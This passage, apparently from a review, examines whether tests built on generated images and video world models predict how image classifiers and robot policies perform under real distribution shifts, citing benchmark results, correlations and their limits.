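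The error can also go the other way. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP classified between 94% and 96% of these pictures correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. If adding fog to the generated pictures then lowered CLIP's accuracy from 95% to 85%, comparing the foggy pictures with the photographs would wrongly suggest that fog had improved accuracy by 10 points.

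In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by starting from real photographs. Their program writes a caption for each one, changes one detail in the caption, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled, and uses Stable Diffusion to edit the picture to match. As a control, they also regenerated the photographs without changing the captions. On 15 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 scored 79.86% on the originals, 79.86% on the regenerated versions and 74.01% on the edited ones. Three other classifiers also scored almost the same on the originals and the regenerated versions, so regeneration alone doesn't explain the drop.

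Changed labels might explain much of the 5.85-point drop in accuracy. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the classifier had correctly labeled 80% of the other 5% before the edit, changed labels would account for about 4 points of the drop. The sample is too small to settle this.

Prabhu and colleagues did not photograph the edited scenes. An earlier diagnostic dataset supports their finding that the ResNet-50 relies on background colour to recognise howler monkeys, but their finding that it relies on the breed of dog to recognise a dog sled has no such support.

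### Generated and real weather

*CNS-Bench* directly compares generated images of bad weather with real photographs. The photographs come from OOD-CV, a collection that covers ten kinds of object and sorts its test photographs by what is unusual about them, such as pose, texture or weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images, then tested it on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten kinds of object in snow, rain and fog, made with slider strengths of up to 3.

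Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a shift strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with fog lowering it the most. At every strength, accuracy was higher on the generated images than on real photographs.

| Weather | Real photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

At a strength of 1.5, the generated test therefore overestimated accuracy on real photographs by roughly 25 to 33 points. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but the real set had only 24 photographs of it. The classifier got 15 of them right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 41% to 81%. OOD-CV labels its photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog, then checked the results by eye.

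They attribute the gap to the real photographs, which differ from the training images in more than weather. Some are noisier or a different size, and some show only part of the object. On this view, only the generated test isolates the effect of weather.

The rival explanation is that generated weather is too easy. A generator may show the object clearly with snow around it, whereas a real snowstorm also hides part of the object and spoils the exposure. In that case, partial visibility and noise would be part of the condition the test should reproduce.

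Testing the classifier on clear-weather photographs with the same quality and framing as the weather photographs would help to decide between the two explanations. If it scored about 70% on those as well, the weather would not be the cause of the low score. If it scored 95%, the generated weather would be too mild. Until someone runs this comparison, the OOD-CV result is a reason not to use accuracy on generated images to predict accuracy on real ones.

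Real photographs can be a poor reference in other ways too. Vendrow and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, and those that showed a given shift, such as "in the snow". For both tasks, the workers picked the generated images more often than images from the Bing search engine. Results on generated images and web photographs can therefore differ because some of the photographs don't show the intended object or shift.

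### Are generated images too easy?

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) offers some support for the rival explanation. It trained a separate ResNet-50 on images from each of 13 generators, then tested each network on new images from the same generator and on real photographs. The table gives four of the results.

| Generator | Accuracy on its own images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
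| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A network trained on real photographs scored 73.0% on the real test set. The paper concludes that classes are easier to tell apart in generated images than in real ones, and in these four cases the newer generators have the larger gaps.

But these networks learned from generated images, so they may have picked up shortcuts specific to each generator. A classifier trained on photographs has not learned those shortcuts, and unshifted generated images were not especially easy for the ResNet-50 in *CNS-Bench*. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that synthetic images were generally harder than real ones for models that take both pictures and text. It suggests that the reason may be unusual backgrounds and proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control.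 Difficulty evidently depends on the generator, the prompts and the model under test, so a tester has to measure it each time.

### What fine-tuning adds

Dünkel and colleagues also tested the realism of their images indirectly, by training on them. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, but fell from 80.15% to 78.11% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

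The generated pictures therefore contain some useful information about real renditions. It is hard to say how much, because ImageNet-R inspired eight of the benchmark's 14 shifts, and the experiment has no control in which the network simply trains for longer on photographs.

*ImageNet-D* does have such a control. Its test set of real images is ObjectNet, for which workers photographed objects while deliberately varying things like the background. Extra training on ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet18's ObjectNet accuracy from 21.51% to 24.78%. Extra training on generated images instead raised it to 26.12%. Most of the gain came from the additional training itself, and using generated images added another 1.3 points. Neither experiment tests whether a classifier fails on the same scenes in generated and real images.

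### Does the order of the models hold?

The finished ImageNet-D benchmark can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose on real images, because Zhang, Pan and colleagues kept only images that four classifiers all misclassified. People then removed images with unclear objects, which left 4,835. Accuracy drops of 50 points or more on this set mostly reflect how the images were selected.

A ranking could still survive it. The table lists ten classifiers in order of their accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs.

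| Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet (real) | ImageNet-D (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.8% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 67.0% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| ResNet101 | 67.7% | 32.3% | 12.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| WideResNet101 | 69.2% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1% | 34.8% | 12.0% |
| CLIP ResNet101 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 22.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1% | 43.7% | 21.6% |
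| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 54.9% | 21.9% |

Across all ten models, accuracy on ImageNet-D has a rank correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with only 0.19 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The generated test correctly showed that the three CLIP models handle unfamiliar scenes far better than their ImageNet scores suggest. This result is more convincing because three of the four classifiers used to select the hard pictures were CLIP models, which should have put CLIP at a disadvantage.

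Among the seven other classifiers, however, the correlation between ImageNet-D and ObjectNet is just 0.43, and ordinary ImageNet accuracy puts them in exactly the right order. The generated test could tell two very different families apart, but for choosing between similar classifiers the ordinary test set was the better guide. (The published comparison includes four more models, which answer questions in words. They chose between only two answers per picture, so their scores are not comparable with the others.)

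Zhang, Pan and colleagues also collected the real ImageNet photographs that all four of their selecting classifiers got wrong. Another CLIP model scored 11.1% on these photographs and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. MiniGPT-4, one of the models that answer in words, scored 65.2% and 72.0%. Shared failures on generated images thus predict fairly well that a new model will also struggle with those images, though somewhat less well than shared failures on photographs do. The experiment doesn't show that a model which misreads a generated bench in a swimming pool would also misread a photograph of one.

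Hand-designed shifts, such as programmed corruptions, are the baseline for tests that use generated images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared programmed corruptions with ACDC, a set of real driving scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Models that did well on one tended strongly to do well on the other. If the aim is only to rank driving models for bad weather, a generator has to improve on programmed corruptions, which take almost no compute.

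Newer generators have not removed the need for real images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. For models trained only on generated images, a higher error on generated test images tended to go with a higher error on real ones. But the paper also found poor performance on real images that the generated images alone could not have revealed.

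### Robots in generated video

Some of the best evidence comes from robotics, where researchers have run the same tests with generated images and on physical robots. The tests evaluate a policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Each movement changes what the cameras record next, so a single image is not enough. Researchers instead use a world model, a video generator that produces the next images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats.

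*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that simulation in a world model preserved the relative ranking of different policies, although realistic contact with objects was hard to generate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) extended the idea to distribution shift. The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

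The researchers tested eight versions of a robot policy in familiar scenes, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The simulation ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

They created each shift by changing the first picture of a scene with an image editor. The edits added a coloured cloth as the background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulation correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most.

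They measured agreement in two ways. One was the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates, which was 0.86. This measure ignores a constant error, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every prediction were 20 points too low. The other was the mean maximum rank violation,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the real success rate in condition i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation puts conditions i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two conditions with nearly equal success rates therefore costs little. The result was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is best. Both figures describe one policy under a handful of conditions, so they are rough. When Choromanski and colleagues compared five policies instead, predictions agreed well with reality for backgrounds and distractions. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

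The team also reproduced individual failures with real props. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The robot behaved the same way in the real versions of both scenes. These are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how many predicted failures did not recur. Some certainly could not recur in reality, because the generator occasionally made an object appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

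The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) instead made tasks easier than they were in reality, although they tracked the differences between three policies reasonably well. That comparison used only five real trials per task and policy. Because world models can err in either direction, no general correction can turn a simulated success rate into a real one. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), also notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and recommends evaluation in world models mainly for comparing policies.

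The closest agreement so far comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). For six policies, each with 90 real sessions, its world model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and an MMRV of 0.002. But the model was given each session's sequence of movements and only had to predict the outcome, so the policies never interpreted a generated image. The result is evidence that the model predicts physical outcomes well. It doesn't show that a policy's vision makes the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones.

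Even a correct ranking can depend on the generator's settings. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies inside five world models. When the world models used only two noise-removal steps per prediction to save time, one policy, Octo, ranked above another, OpenVLA, in some of them, the reverse of their order on the real robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

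*WorldFailBench* (2026) directly tests whether failures match. It runs the same policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot, and records how and at what stage each attempt fails. The failures differed in ways that success rates did not reveal, even in the world model whose success rates best tracked those in the reference environment. Such a model may be enough for choosing which policy to deploy, but a developer deciding what to repair still has to check whether the same failure occurs on the real robot.
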